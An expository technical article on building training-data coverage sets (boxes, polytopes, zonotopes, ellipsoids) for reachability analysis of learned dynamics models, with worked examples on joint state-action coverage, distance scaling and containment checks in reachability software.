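# Set representations of training-data coverage for reachability analysis of learned dynamics

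## Learned dynamics, reachable sets and data coverage

A learned dynamics model is a function, now usually a neural network, that predicts a physical system's next state from its current state and the action a controller applies. Engineers fit one to recorded samples when they cannot write down the equations of motion, as with a robot that pushes an object across a table. Reachability analysis computes, for each time step, a set containing every state the system could occupy. If none of these sets overlaps a forbidden region, this proves that the system cannot enter that region.

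A reachability proof applies to whole regions of states, but the samples that support the learned model are a finite list of points. A coverage set is a region built from those points to represent the part of the state space they cover, so that one can check whether the regions in the proof stay inside it. The terms "validity domain", "trusted domain" and "trust region" mean much the same thing.

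### Proofs about the model

The state is x, the action is u and the true dynamics are f, so the next state is f(x,u). The engineer doesn't know f, but has N samples, each a state, an action and the state that followed, and a model g fitted to them. This notation follows *Planning with Learned Dynamics* (Knuth, Chou and colleagues, 2020). A controller π closes the loop by choosing the action from the state, u = π(x). A state-action pair (x,u) is a point in a joint space whose dimension d is the number of state variables plus the number of action variables.

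Starting from a set R₀ of initial states, the analyst computes R₁, R₂ and so on such that

Rₖ₊₁ ⊇ { g(x, π(x)) : x ∈ Rₖ }.

Everything depends on the sign ⊇, "contains". For many kinds of system no algorithm can decide in finitely many steps whether a state is reachable, as Althoff, Frehse and Girard (2021), in *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis*, explain, so tools settle for an over-approximation: a computed set that provably contains the true reachable set. The error then falls on the safe side. If the larger set misses the forbidden region, so does the true one. If the larger set touches it, the analyst has learned nothing yet. (One can also work backward from a target set to the states that lead there. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) recommends the forward version for checking a system from one particular set of starting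 states.)

How loose the computed sets are depends on the system. In *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, Shen and Chou (2026) computed a reachable set for the tip of a ten-joint planar arm. The set was 0.84 wide in one coordinate, while 100,000 sampled runs spanned only 0.48. Cutting the initial set into 512 pieces reduced the computed width to 0.74. The true width lies between the sampled and computed widths. This looseness matters for coverage because an inflated reachable set can extend beyond the region covered by the training data when the true set does not.

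Speed is less of an obstacle than it was. The same tool bounds 100 steps of six coupled quadrotors, with 72 state variables in all, in about 0.2 seconds on one graphics card, and it accepts neural networks for both the dynamics and the controller. But Shen and Chou write that its guarantees are "with respect to the learned dynamics".

### A one-dimensional example

Take one state variable and one action, and let the true system be

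f(x,u) = x + u + 2·max(0, x − 2),

so that an extra push sets in once x passes 2. All the samples come from states between 0 and 2 and actions between −1 and 1. In that range the extra term is zero, and a linear fit gives g(x,u) = x + u with no training error at all. It would show no error on held-out data from the same range either.

The controller is π(x) = 0.6 − 0.2x, and the forbidden region is x ≥ 4. With this controller, the model g maps x to 0.8x + 0.6. From the initial interval [1, 1.5], the reachable sets are [1.4, 1.8], then [1.72, 2.04], then [1.976, 2.232]. They approach 3 but never pass it, because 0.8x + 0.6 is below 3 whenever x is. The model therefore never reaches the forbidden region, and the computed sets are exact.

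Starting from x = 1.5, the true system goes to 1.8, 2.04, 2.31, 3.07 and 5.21, and it is in the forbidden region at the fifth step.

The proof was correct for g, but from the second step on it relied on values of g at states where nobody had taken a sample. At that step, the joint reachable set (the reachable states paired with the actions the controller takes in them) contains the pair (2.04, 0.192), which lies outside the sampled rectangle. A containment check, which tests whether every such pair lies in the coverage set, would have detected this three steps before the real system failed. The sets up to that step are valid for f, because every pair used to compute them lay inside the rectangle, where g and f agree.

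Reachability specialists know this gap from hand-written models. Althoff and colleagues list conformance checking as a separate task, which is to ensure that the model captures the real system's behaviour, or at least all the recorded behaviour. In the example, g would pass a check against the recorded behaviour because it reproduces every sample exactly.

### From points to a region

The data in the example filled a known rectangle, but more often the engineer has only a list of samples. A finite set of points has zero volume, so any reachable set with volume lies almost entirely outside it, however many samples are added. The exact pairs (x, π(x)) over an interval of states form only a curve in the joint space, but even that curve passes through at most finitely many samples. The engineer therefore needs a rule for extending the points to a region. One option is to draw a single shape around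 all or nearly all of them (an enclosing set). Another is to put a small ball or box (a cell) around each sample and take the union. The data do not determine which rule to use, so whoever builds the set has to choose one and justify it.

The idea goes back to 1994, when Courrieu defined a neural network's domain of validity as the convex hull of its training points, the smallest convex set containing them. *A Relaxation Algorithm for Estimating the Domain of Validity* (Pelillo, 1996) describes this work. Courrieu called a new input's distance from the hull its "exteriority" and found in experiments that the network's error typically grew with it, though low exteriority did not ensure a correct answer. One of Courrieu's three algorithms already replaced the hull with a sphere enclosing it, giving up some accuracy for a simpler shape.

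Engineers often look for the best operating point of a system, such as a chemical process, by searching over a learned model of it. The search can end far from the data, at a point that looks optimal only because the model is wrong there. *Obey validity limits of data-driven models* (Schweidtmann, Weber and colleagues, 2020) defines the validity domain as the region that the training data cover densely enough, and reports that most earlier work bounded each input separately. The resulting box suits data from a regular grid of simulations better than industrial records, which seldom fill it. *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (Zhu and Burer, 2025) lists later alternatives, including slightly enlarged hulls and classifiers that learn to recognise outliers.

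Robot planning adopted the same idea, calling it a trusted domain. Knuth and colleagues build theirs from balls around training pairs. *Model Error Propagation via Learned Contraction Metrics for Safe Feedback Motion Planning* (2021) also uses a trusted domain of states and controls together, and its planner must keep the whole nominal trajectory inside it. This is stricter than in optimisation, where only a single point, the solution, has to lie in the domain. Reachability analysis is stricter still, because an entire set has to fit inside the domain at every step.

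### The basic shapes

The three samples (0,0), (2,1) and (1,2) are enough to show the shapes that recur in this work. The first coordinate is the state, the second is the action, and z denotes a point in the joint state-action space.

A box bounds each coordinate separately:

{ z : lⱼ ≤ zⱼ ≤ hⱼ for every coordinate j }.

In the smallest box around a dataset, lⱼ and hⱼ are the smallest and largest values of coordinate j among the samples. Here this box is the square [0,2] × [0,2].

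A polytope is a bounded region with flat faces, and there are two ways to write one down. By its vertices v₁, …, vᵣ it is the set of their weighted averages,

{ λ₁v₁ + … + λᵣvᵣ : λᵢ ≥ 0, λ₁ + … + λᵣ = 1 }.

The half-space representation of a polytope is { z : Az ≤ b }, where each row of the matrix A and the corresponding entry of b give one linear inequality. For the triangle whose vertices are the three samples, the inequalities are x − 2u ≤ 0, u − 2x ≤ 0 and x + u ≤ 3.

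A zonotope is a centre c plus all combinations of given vectors g₁, …, gₚ, its generators, with weights between −1 and 1:

{ c + α₁g₁ + … + αₚgₚ : −1 ≤ αᵢ ≤ 1 }.

With centre (1.5, 1.5) and generators (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), this zonotope is a parallelogram. Three of its corners are the samples. The fourth is at (3, 3), where there are no data. A zonotope is always symmetric about its centre, so one with a corner at (0, 0) must also have a corner at (3, 3).

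An ellipsoid has a centre c and a positive definite symmetric matrix Q, which fixes its axes:

{ z : (z − c)ᵀ Q (z − c) ≤ 1 }.

That is the convention of Althoff and colleagues. Other papers, including *Sparse Spectrahedral Shadows for State Estimation and Reachability Analysis* (2025), use Q⁻¹ in place of Q, so putting a matrix from one convention into the other's formula gives the wrong ellipsoid. The smallest ellipse around the three samples has centre (1,1) and, in Althoff's convention, a matrix Q with ones on the diagonal and −½ off it. Its equation is (x−1)² − (x−1)(u−1) + (u−1)² ≤ 1, and all three samples lie on its edge.

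A sublevel set is the most general of these shapes. It consists of all points at which a chosen function μ is at or below a level γ:

{ z : μ(z) ≤ γ }.

The ellipse is one such set, with a quadratic μ. Other functions can give nonconvex or disconnected sets. Let μ(z) be the product of the squared distances from z to the three samples, a polynomial of degree six. At γ = 0.5, the set consists of three separate regions, one around each sample. At γ = 2, the regions around (2,1) and (1,2) have merged, while the one around (0,0) remains separate. At γ = 4, there is a single region. With the samples and μ fixed, γ determines whether the gaps between the samples count as covered.

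Some of the shapes take many more numbers to store than others. Each quadrotor in Shen and Chou's swarm has 12 state variables and three actions, so d = 15. A box then needs 30 numbers, and an ellipsoid needs d(d+3)/2 = 135, by Althoff and colleagues' counts. Storing the same box as a polytope takes 480 numbers using its half-spaces, or 491,520 using its 2¹⁵ vertices.

### Covering radius and tightness

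Whoever uses a coverage set D asserts that every point of D has a sample nearby. The covering radius puts a number on "nearby". It is the largest distance from any point of D to its nearest sample,

sup over z in D of minᵢ ‖z − zᵢ‖,

where zᵢ are the sampled pairs. Knuth and colleagues call it dispersion; in a one-dimensional illustration of theirs, where D is the interval from −1 to 2, it comes to 0.36. A small covering radius does not by itself bound the model's error, because the error can still change quickly between one sample and the next, and a bound on that rate of change has to come from somewhere else.

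Tightness is how little empty space a coverage set adds around the samples. The samples have no volume of their own to compare with, so the plainest measure is to set the volumes (in two dimensions, the areas) of different sets around the same samples side by side. For the four enclosing shapes above:

| Shape around the three samples | Area | Covering radius |
|---|---|---|
| Triangle (convex hull) | 1.50 | 1.18 |
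| Parallelogram (zonotope) | 3.00 | 2.24 |
| Smallest ellipse | 3.63 | 1.20 |
| Smallest box | 4.00 | 1.25 |

The parallelogram ranks differently in the two columns. It has a smaller area than the ellipse or the box, but its empty corner at (3,3) lies 2.24 from the nearest sample, nearly twice the largest such distance in either of the other two sets. An engineer who chose by area alone would prefer it to the box, and would then accept reachable sets that extend into that corner. Even the triangle, which has the smallest area of any convex set containing these samples, has an interior point 1.18 from all three.

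## Why coverage must be defined over states and actions together

Two datasets can contain the same states and the same actions but pair them differently, and so support a learned model in different parts of the joint state-action space. Comparing the reachable states with the sampled states, and separately the controller's actions with the sampled actions, misses this difference, although each comparison involves fewer dimensions than a single check in the joint space.

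### A band inside a rectangle

Suppose an engineer collects data while an existing controller runs, and adds a little random variation to its actions. The states x range over [−1, 1] and the actions are u = −x + w, with |w| at most 0.2. Plotted with x on one axis and u on the other, the samples fill a narrow diagonal band,

{ (x,u) : |x| ≤ 1, |u + x| ≤ 0.2 }.

The engineer now wants to verify a new controller, u = 0.5x. In state 0.8 it applies the action 0.4. The data contain many states near 0.8 and many actions near 0.4, so both separate checks pass. But no sample combines the two, because states near 0.8 always came with actions between about −1 and −0.6. At (0.8, 0.4), the sum u + x is 1.2, six times the largest value in the band. The new controller stays inside the band only when |1.5x| ≤ 0.2, or |x| is at most about 0.13.

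Checking states and actions separately amounts to using the whole rectangle as the coverage set. The actions run from −1.2 to 1.2, so the rectangle has area 2 × 2.4 = 4.8. The band has area 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, so five sixths of the rectangle contains no data. In a robot with three independent joints that all behave this way, the data would fill 1/216 of the corresponding box.

An optimiser can end up in these empty parts. Yang, Balaprakash and Leyffer (2021), in *Modeling Design and Control Problems Involving Neural Network Surrogates*, used a neural network that predicts a car engine's nitrogen oxide, carbon monoxide and torque from its fuel injection, speed and compression ratio. The training data came from 64 trips, each with 1,500 observations one second apart. They searched for the settings that would minimise emissions over a trip while delivering the required torque. When they bounded each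 input only by its extreme values in the training data, the search moved to combinations of fuel and engine speed with no training data, where the network predicted negative emissions.

Yang and colleagues then required the inputs to lie in the convex hull of the training data, and the solutions resembled the recorded drives more closely. The hull was only a "small sliver of the feasible set", just as the band is a small part of the rectangle. They note that this constraint may exclude the engine's true optimum. The earlier error was easy to notice because the prediction was negative. An equally wrong prediction slightly above zero would have looked like a plausible result for a very clean engine.

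### What the data leave undetermined

A linear system shows why the model can be so wrong outside the band. Let the next state be x′ = ax + bu, and remove the random variation, so that every sample has u = −x exactly. Every sample then satisfies x′ = (a − b)x, and the data determine only the difference a − b. For any number t, a model with coefficients a + t and b + t fits all the samples perfectly. Under the new controller u = 0.5x it predicts

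(a + t)x + (b + t)·0.5x = (a + 0.5b)x + 1.5tx,

which for positive t is off by 1.5t|x|. More data from the old controller would not help, since they would fit every t equally well.

*Data informativity* (van Waarde, Eising and colleagues, 2019) gives the general condition for noise-free data from a linear system x′ = Ax + Bu with n state variables and m action variables. Each sample becomes one column of a matrix, with the state stacked on top of the action, so the column has n + m numbers. The data determine A and B uniquely if and only if this matrix has rank n + m. In the example every column is a multiple of (1, −1), so the rank is 1 when it should be 2. The states alone have full rank, and so do the actions alone, so checking them separately would miss the problem.

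Engineers usually ensure this rank by making the input vary enough, a property called persistent excitation. *Formulas for Data-driven Control* (De Persis and Tesi, 2019) defines it using a matrix whose first row is the input sequence, whose second row is the same sequence shifted by one step, and so on for L rows (with several inputs, L blocks of rows). The input is persistently exciting of order L if this matrix has full row rank. For a controllable linear system, a lemma by Willems and coworkers guarantees the rank condition whenever the order is at least n + 1. This takes at least (m + 1)n + m samples, or three in the one-dimensional example. The controller u = −x can't provide such an input without added variation, because each action is (a − b) times the previous one, so the second row is a multiple of the first.

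Adding back the variation w restores rank 2, but the matrix remains close to rank 1. De Persis and Tesi show how to predict the effect of a new controller directly from the data by finding weights that combine the sampled pairs into the new pair, then applying the same weights to the sampled next states. Suppose the two samples are (1, −0.8) and (1, −1.2), at the edges of the band. The pair (1, −0.9), which lies between them, has weights 0.75 and 0.25. The pair (1, 0.5), which the new controller would produce, has weights 4.25 and −3.25. An error of 0.01 in each measured next state can therefore shift the second prediction by 0.075, but the first by only 0.01. *Robust Fundamental Lemma for Data-driven Control* (2022) handles such cases by replacing the yes-or-no rank test with a lower limit on the matrix's smallest singular value, which falls to zero as the band narrows to a line.

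Reachability methods that work directly from data rely on the same condition. *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis from Noisy Data* (2021) encloses every linear model consistent with the samples and a noise bound, and assumes that the stacked matrix has full row rank. *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (2026), by Huang, Zhang and colleagues, makes the same assumption for the least-squares model at the centre of its method.

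A neural network needs samples near every state-action pair at which the proof uses it, even if the data have full rank. The weights 4.25 and −3.25 give a valid prediction only because the system is linear. If the true dynamics included a term such as max(0, |u + x| − 0.2), the samples would not reveal it, because it is zero throughout the band but equals 1 at (0.8, 0.4).

Some tasks need less than joint coverage of states and actions. Van Waarde and colleagues prove that data can be enough to find a stabilising controller even when they don't identify the system. For instance, if the data were recorded under u = −x and |a − b| < 1, the data are enough to prove that this controller is stable, whatever a and b are, but they give no information about u = 0.5x. Prior knowledge can also reduce the coverage needed. If B is known, full rank of the states alone identifies A, according to *Data-Driven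 Output Feedback based Analysis and Control for Unknown Discrete-Time Linear System* (2026). The same reasoning extends to nonlinear systems of the form x′ = h(x) + Bu. An engineer who knows B can subtract Bu from each recorded next state and learn only h, so coverage of the states is enough.

### Support in offline reinforcement learning

Offline reinforcement learning trains a controller on a fixed set of recorded transitions. The learned controller tends to choose actions that the data don't contain, so researchers have had to define which actions count as supported. *ReFORM* (2026) restricts the action in each state to the support of the behaviour policy, the controller that generated the data. The support is the set of actions to which that policy gave positive probability density in that state. *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025)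 instead counts an action as supported if its density exceeds a small threshold ε.

In the band example, the support in state 0.8 is the interval from −1 to −0.6. The intervals for all sampled states together form the band. But this kind of definition only covers actions in a given state, and a reachability proof also requires checking whether the data contain that state. *Lyapunov Density Models* (Kang, Gradu and colleagues, 2022) covers both by using the joint density of states and actions. Its in-distribution set contains the state-action pairs at which this density is at least some level c.

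Other methods use disagreement between models. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes MOReL, a 2020 algorithm that trains several dynamics models on the same data and labels a state-action pair unknown if their predictions differ by more than a threshold. With data from u = −x, two linear models with different values of t differ by |t₁ − t₂|·|x + u|, so the pairs that pass correctly form a band around the data. This works only if the models have different values of t. Least squares with a pseudoinverse picks the smallest coefficients that fit, so every model gets the same t on noise-free data. The models then agree everywhere and the test accepts (0.8, 0.4), so agreement is weaker evidence of coverage than a nearby sample.

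### Keeping each action with its state

The reachable set must also keep states and actions together. Suppose the reachable states at some step are the interval [0.5, 0.7] and the controller is u = −0.9x. Every state-action pair then has u + x = 0.1x, which is between 0.05 and 0.07 and well inside the band. Many tools return the range of the controller's outputs separately, here [−0.63, −0.45]. Combining the two intervals gives a rectangle that contains (0.7, −0.45), a pair the controller never produces. The check fails because u + x is 0.25 at that point, which is outside the band.

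A zonotope avoids the false alarm if the state and the action share a generator. Write the state as x = 0.6 + 0.1α, with α between −1 and 1. The action is then u = −0.54 − 0.09α, with the same α. Stacking the two gives a joint zonotope with centre (0.6, −0.54) and the single generator (0.1, −0.09), which is the exact line segment of pairs. On this segment

u + x = 0.06 + 0.01α,

so it lies between 0.05 and 0.07, as it should. Giving the action its own weight β would bring back the rectangle, because u + x would then be 0.06 + 0.1α − 0.09β, which ranges from −0.13 to 0.25.

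Trapiello, Combastel and Zolghadri (2023), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes*, extend this to neural network controllers by labelling each generator, so that the software can tell which ones two sets share. They replace each neuron's nonlinear function by a straight line plus an error term with a new weight of its own. For a small example, let the controller be

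u = −0.9x + 0.3·max(0, x − 0.6).

For x in [0.5, 0.7], the input z = x − 0.6 to its one neuron lies between −0.1 and 0.1. On that interval max(0, z) is never more than 0.025 away from the line 0.5z + 0.025. Substituting the line and an error weight β gives

u = −0.5325 − 0.075α + 0.0075β.

The joint zonotope now has generators (0.1, −0.075) and (0, 0.0075), and u + x ranges from 0.035 to 0.1 over it. The true range is 0.05 to 0.1, so the zonotope overestimates it only slightly and still fits in the band.

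Sharing generators between the state and the action tightens the next reachable set as well as the current joint set. Trapiello and colleagues work through the system x′ = sin(x) − u + 0.1w, with x in [0, 1] and a two-neuron controller. They enclose the next state in the interval [−0.10, 0.80]. With the same coefficients but separate weights for the state and the action, the interval would be [−0.50, 1.20].

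A controller that tracks a planned trajectory applies the planned action plus a correction, and a large correction can move the action away from the training data even if the plan stays close to them. *Model Error Propagation via Learned Contraction Metrics for Safe Feedback Motion Planning* allows for this by requiring the planned state-action pair to lie within r − e − v of a training pair, where r is the radius of the balls in its trusted domain, e bounds the tracking error in the state, and v bounds the correction to the action. For example, with r = 0.5, e = 0.1 and v = 0.2, the planned pair must lie within 0.2 of a training pair.

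### A next state without an action

A model predicts a state, but a coverage set over the joint space contains state-action pairs, so a predicted state cannot be tested for membership on its own. Knuth and colleagues met this problem in their planner, which builds a tree of states by trying out actions. Whether a newly predicted state x′ lies in the trusted domain is "not well defined", because the planner has not yet chosen an action for it. The planner therefore first accepts x′ if some action would form a trusted pair with it, which in practice means that x′ is close enough to a sampled state. When it later extends the tree from x′ with an action u′, it checks the pair (x′, u′).

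Knuth and colleagues call the first check optimistic. In the band example, the state 0.8 passes because the data contain the pair (0.8, −0.8). If the planner then tries the action 0.4, the second check rejects it and the planner can try another. A fixed controller always takes the action π(x′) in x′, so someone verifying it cannot choose a different action, and passing the first check does not show that the pair (x′, π(x′)) is covered. The analyst has to form the joint reachable set of states and actions at every step and check it before applying the model again. Only the last reachable set needs no check, because no prediction starts from it.

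A planner that chooses a trusted pair can still reach a state from which it must eventually leave the data. Suppose the dynamics are x′ = 2x + 0.5u, with the same band of data. For actions in the band, the next state is 1.5x + 0.5w. Starting from x = 0.3 and always choosing w = −0.2, the best option, the system goes to 0.35, 0.43, 0.54, 0.71, 0.96 and then 1.34, which is beyond the data. The system can stay in the band indefinitely only if it starts with |x| ≤ 0.2, a fifth of the sampled range.

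Kang and colleagues formalise this with state-action control-invariant sets. From every pair in such a set, some sequence of later actions keeps all the following pairs in the set. To find one, they first assign each pair the negative logarithm of its density. They then repeatedly replace each pair's value with the larger of that initial value and the lowest value available at the next state. In the limit without discounting, the value reflects the lowest density the system must pass through even with the best later actions. How much of the data stays in the invariant set depends on how the engineer collected it. In the paper's two-dimensional unstable system, data from random actions gave only a very small invariant set at high density, while data from a noisy stabilising controller gave one that covered most of the dense region. The calculation requires the dynamics, which Kang and colleagues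 must estimate from the same transitions, so the invariant set is also subject to error.

### Other inputs to the model

The same rule applies to anything else the model takes as input. If a model predicts from the current state, the previous state, the action and a payload mass, each sample is a point in the joint space of all four inputs, and the coverage set must be a subset of that space. Successive states often lie in a narrow band. If the recorded state never changes by more than 0.1 in one step, the data contain no pair of successive states 0 and 0.5, even if both values occur often.

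Which generators the reachable sets should share depends on how the inputs vary over time. Trapiello and colleagues give a disturbance new generators at every step, because its next value doesn't depend on its previous one. A payload mass stays the same throughout a run, so it should keep one generator. The compression ratio in the study by Yang and colleagues is also fixed, because the engine's designer chooses it once, while fuel injection and engine speed vary from second to second.

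Ignoring the dependence between states and actions can make the computed reachable set much larger. In an example by Trapiello and colleagues, a controller holds its action u₀ for two steps of the system x₁ = −x₀ + u₀, x₂ = −x₁ + u₀, where x₀ and u₀ both lie in [−1, 1]. Substitution gives x₂ = x₀, so x₂ also lies in [−1, 1]. Treating x₁ and u₀ as independent gives [−3, 3] instead. Software that limits the number of generators can lose the same dependence, because it merges less important generators into new, independent ones. If the model uses past states or fixed parameters, their generators need to be excluded from this merging.

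If an input never varied in the data, the coverage set has zero width in that direction. For example, if the payload was 2 kilograms in every run, the data support a proof only for that mass, unless the engineer knows from another source how mass affects the dynamics. Noise that acts on the real system but is not an input to the model has no coordinate in the joint space, so the analyst has to account for it in the bound on the model's error.

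### Distances in mixed units

Joint state-action spaces mix metres, radians, newtons and volts, so the distance between two state-action pairs depends on the units. Knuth and colleagues use unweighted Euclidean distance. In their quadrotor data, each position ranges over an interval of length 2 and each angle over 0.31 radians. A ball of radius 0.134, about the smallest their method allows there, spans 85% of an angle's range but only 13% of a position's.

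Rescaling an axis changes the shape of the balls, and therefore which pairs the coverage set contains. The choice of distance does not by itself make their error bound wrong, however. The bound multiplies the distance to a sample by the largest rate at which the error can change with distance, and it holds in any units as long as both are expressed in the same units.

There are three common ways to scale. Range scaling divides each coordinate by half its range in the data. Covariance whitening measures distance in standard deviations and takes correlations into account. With Σ for the covariance matrix of the samples, the distance between z and z′ is

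√( (z − z′)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − z′) ).

Sensitivity scaling multiplies each coordinate by how much the model's prediction changes when that coordinate changes by one unit.

These can lead to opposite conclusions about the same data. In the band, x and w are spread evenly and independently over their ranges, and the model is x′ = x + 0.1u. Suppose the samples are so sparse that (0.5, −0.5) is the nearest one to each of the pairs below. The engineer knows that (0.8, −0.8) lies in the band and sets the radius for each scaling just large enough to include it.

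| Pair | u + x | Range scaling | Whitening | Sensitivity scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, −0.8), sets the radius | 0 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.30 |
| (0.65, −0.35) | 0.3 | 0.20, inside | 2.61, outside | 0.15, inside |
| (0.5, 0.4) | 0.9 | 0.75, outside | 7.79, outside | 0.09, inside |

The last two pairs both lie outside the band, but only whitening rejects both. Range scaling accepts (0.65, −0.35) because it weights a move across the band much like a move along it. Whitening penalises a move across the band because w has a standard deviation of only 0.115 in the data.

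Sensitivity scaling accepts even (0.5, 0.4), because changing the action by 0.9 changes the prediction by only 0.09. This would be reasonable if the engineer had an independent reason to believe that the real system responds so weakly to the action, but it is circular if the sensitivity comes from the fitted model. With data from u = −x, the fitted coefficient on the action is b + t for an arbitrary t, so it could be zero, and the distance would then not depend on the action.

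Whitening fails when u = −x exactly, because the covariance matrix then has no inverse, which is the same rank failure as before. It also corrects only for linear relationships. If the old controller was u = x² and the states are spread evenly over [−1, 1], the covariance between x and u is zero. Whitening then only rescales the two axes, and the empty space on either side of the curve counts as no farther away than the curve.

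## What the reachability computation has to check

A coverage set D is useful in a proof because it comes with an error bound: for every state-action pair (x,u) in D, the model's prediction g(x,u) lies within a known distance ε of the true next state f(x,u). Knuth and colleagues compute this distance as

ε = L·b + e,

where b is the covering radius of D, e is the model's largest error on the samples in D, and L bounds how fast the error can change from one pair to another. In their one-dimensional illustration this gives 0.192 × 0.363 + 0.116 = 0.186. Outside D there is no bound, and the true next state could be anywhere.

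### The loop

At each step k, starting from k = 0, the analyst does the following in this order:

1. Form a joint reachable set Jₖ that contains (x, π(x)) for every x in Rₖ.
2. Check that Jₖ ⊆ D, and stop if it isn't.
3. Apply g to Jₖ and widen the result by ε in every direction. This gives Rₖ₊₁.

The proof is by induction. Suppose the true state at step k lies in Rₖ. Then the pair of that state and the controller's action lies in Jₖ and, because the check passed, in D. On D, f and g differ by at most ε, so the next true state lies in Rₖ₊₁. Since the initial state lies in R₀ by assumption, the true state stays within the computed sets as long as every check passes.

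If the check first fails at step m, the set Rₘ is still valid, because all the pairs used to compute it were in D. Rₘ₊₁ and all later sets are not valid, even if the later checks pass. Take the one-dimensional system from the first section, whose model g(x,u) = x + u is exact on the sampled rectangle but omits the term 2(x − 2) that the true system adds beyond x = 2. Let the controller be u = 2.7 − 1.5x and start from [1.2, 1.3]. The first reachable set is [2.05, 2.1], which is outside the data. Continuing anyway gives [1.65, 1.675] at the second step, which is back inside the rectangle, as are all later sets. But the true states at the second step fill the interval [1.775, 1.85], which doesn't overlap the computed one.

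A failed check does not show that the system is unsafe. The analyst may be able to continue with a tighter reachable set, for instance by splitting the initial set, or with more data. *Algorithmic Verification of Continuous and Hybrid Systems* (Maler, 2014) describes a similar loop for known nonlinear equations. The analyst replaces the equations with a linear model whose error bound holds in a domain around the current set, and computes until the reachable set leaves that domain. The analyst then undoes the last step, builds a new linear model around the current set and resumes. With learned dynamics there are no equations to linearise again, so extending the domain requires new samples.

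The widening in the third step matters for coverage as well as for safety, because it keeps track of where the real system may have drifted. In a two-dimensional test, Knuth and colleagues planned trajectories whose pairs all lay at least ε inside D. With a feedback controller that corrected the deviation at every step, the real system never strayed more than 0.199 from the plan in 70 runs, against a bound of ε = 0.215. When they executed plans of this kind without feedback, the largest deviation averaged 12.8. The plans had stayed in D, but the real system drifted to the edge of D, left it and diverged. (A planner that ignored D, and also skipped the check that a suitable feedback action exists, averaged 8.7 even with feedback.)

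### Continuous time

Some learned models predict the rate of change of the state instead of the next state. The proof then relies on the model at every moment between two time steps, so the pairs at all those moments must lie in D.

Suppose the state circles the origin at radius 1, turning one radian per second, and D ends at x₁ = 0.997. With a time step of 0.2 seconds, the state can go from an angle of −0.1 to an angle of 0.1. Its first coordinate is 0.995 at both ends, inside D, but reaches 1 halfway, outside D. Maler describes one remedy, which is to take the convex hull of the sets at the start and end of the step and push its faces outward far enough to contain the curved path. Here the hull of the two endpoints is a segment at x₁ = 0.995, which has to extend outward by 0.005. A digital controller usually holds its action until the next measurement, so the analyst pairs each state in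 this enclosure with the action chosen at the start of the step.

The enclosure is valid only if the error bound holds throughout the step, and the bound holds only while the system is in D. To avoid circular reasoning, the computation can first assume that the bound holds everywhere, then check that the resulting enclosure lies strictly inside D. If it does, the enclosure is valid, because the true trajectory is continuous and cannot leave D during the step. To leave, it would have to reach the boundary of D for a first time. The bound would have applied up to that moment, so the trajectory would still be in the enclosure, which doesn't touch the boundary.

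If a model predicts only the state one step later, checking at the sampling times is enough, but the proof covers only those times.

### Containment, intersection and clipping

Containment holds if every pair in Jₖ lies in D, and an intersection test succeeds if at least one pair does. Clipping discards the pairs outside D and continues with the rest. CORA, a MATLAB toolbox for reachability analysis, implements these operations as `contains`, `isIntersecting` and `and`. The first argument of `contains` is the outer set, so `contains(D,J)` tests whether J lies in D.

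The choice of check affects the result for the same system with the first section's controller, π(x) = 0.6 − 0.2x. The reachable states at step 2 were [1.72, 2.04], and the data end at 2. Seven eighths of this interval is covered, so an intersection test succeeds, while a containment test correctly fails. Clipping the interval to the data leaves [1.72, 2]. The model maps that to [1.976, 2.2], which is clipped to [1.976, 2]. The next step gives [2.181, 2.2], which lies entirely outside the data, so the clipped set is empty from then on. An empty set does not overlap the forbidden region x ≥ 4, so a program that clips will report no violation at any later step, although the true system can be in that region at step 5.

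Clipping proves that if every pair the system has visited so far lies in D, then its current state lies in the computed set. This statement is true in the example, but no trajectory meets its condition from step 4 on.

The conditional statement is useful when something else accounts for the discarded part. Maler describes a method that divides the state space into cubes, each with its own linear model and error bound. When the reachable set crosses a border, the part on the border becomes the initial set for the neighbouring cube's model, so the analysis loses no trajectory. The set can spread into so many neighbours that Maler considers the method impractical beyond three dimensions. An engineer with a learned model could similarly switch to a backup controller whenever the system is about to leave D, but would need a separate proof that the backup keeps the system safe when it starts from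 those states.

Clipping can also fail in practice because the intersection of two zonotopes is generally not a zonotope. CORA instead returns a zonotope that encloses the intersection and may extend outside D. If it does, a program that treats the clipped set as covered will apply the model in regions where the model has no error bound.

### Which set to enlarge and which to shrink

The analyst rarely knows either set exactly. If the computed Jₖ contains the true one and the D used in the check lies inside the set on which ε holds, passing the check still implies that the true pairs are covered. Enlarging D requires recalculating ε, but shrinking it does not, because a bound that holds on a set also holds on all its subsets.

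Reachability software generally enlarges sets, which is right for Jₖ but wrong for D. When the chosen shape can't represent a result exactly, CORA returns a set that encloses it. Its `reduce` function replaces a zonotope with a larger one that has fewer generators, and its conversion from a zonotope to a box returns a box that encloses the zonotope.

The check can pass a false claim of coverage if the analyst enlarges both the coverage set D and the joint reachable set. Let D be the triangle with corners (0,0), (2,1) and (1,2), and let the true joint reachable set be the segment from (1.4, 0.2) to (1.8, 0.5). Every point (x, u) of the triangle satisfies x − 2u ≤ 0, but on the segment x − 2u is between 0.8 and 1, so D covers none of the reachable pairs. The smallest box around the segment is [1.4, 1.8] × [0.2, 0.5], and the smallest box around the triangle is [0,2] × [0,2]. The first box lies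 inside the second, so the check passes. If the analyst had enlarged only the segment, the check would have correctly failed.

Mitchell, Budzis and Bolyachevets (2019), in *Invariant, Viability and Discriminating Kernel Under-Approximation via Zonotope Scaling*, describe the same asymmetry elsewhere in safety analysis. Analysts over-approximate the states a system can reach, but must under-approximate the states from which it can be kept safe. Mitchell and colleagues add that, in practice, a shape that suits one kind of analysis rarely suits the other.

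CORA's containment check accepts a tolerance to allow for rounding errors. A larger tolerance makes the check more likely to count points near the boundary of D as inside. This in effect enlarges D, so the analyst should shrink D by at least as much before running the check.

### Testing a zonotope against half-spaces

If D is a polytope given by inequalities aᵀz ≤ b, and the joint reachable set is a zonotope with centre c and generators g₁, …, gₚ, there is an exact test that needs only arithmetic. The largest value of aᵀz over the zonotope is

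aᵀc + |aᵀg₁| + … + |aᵀgₚ|,

because each weight can independently take whichever of the values 1 and −1 makes its term positive. The zonotope lies in D if and only if this number is at most b for every inequality.

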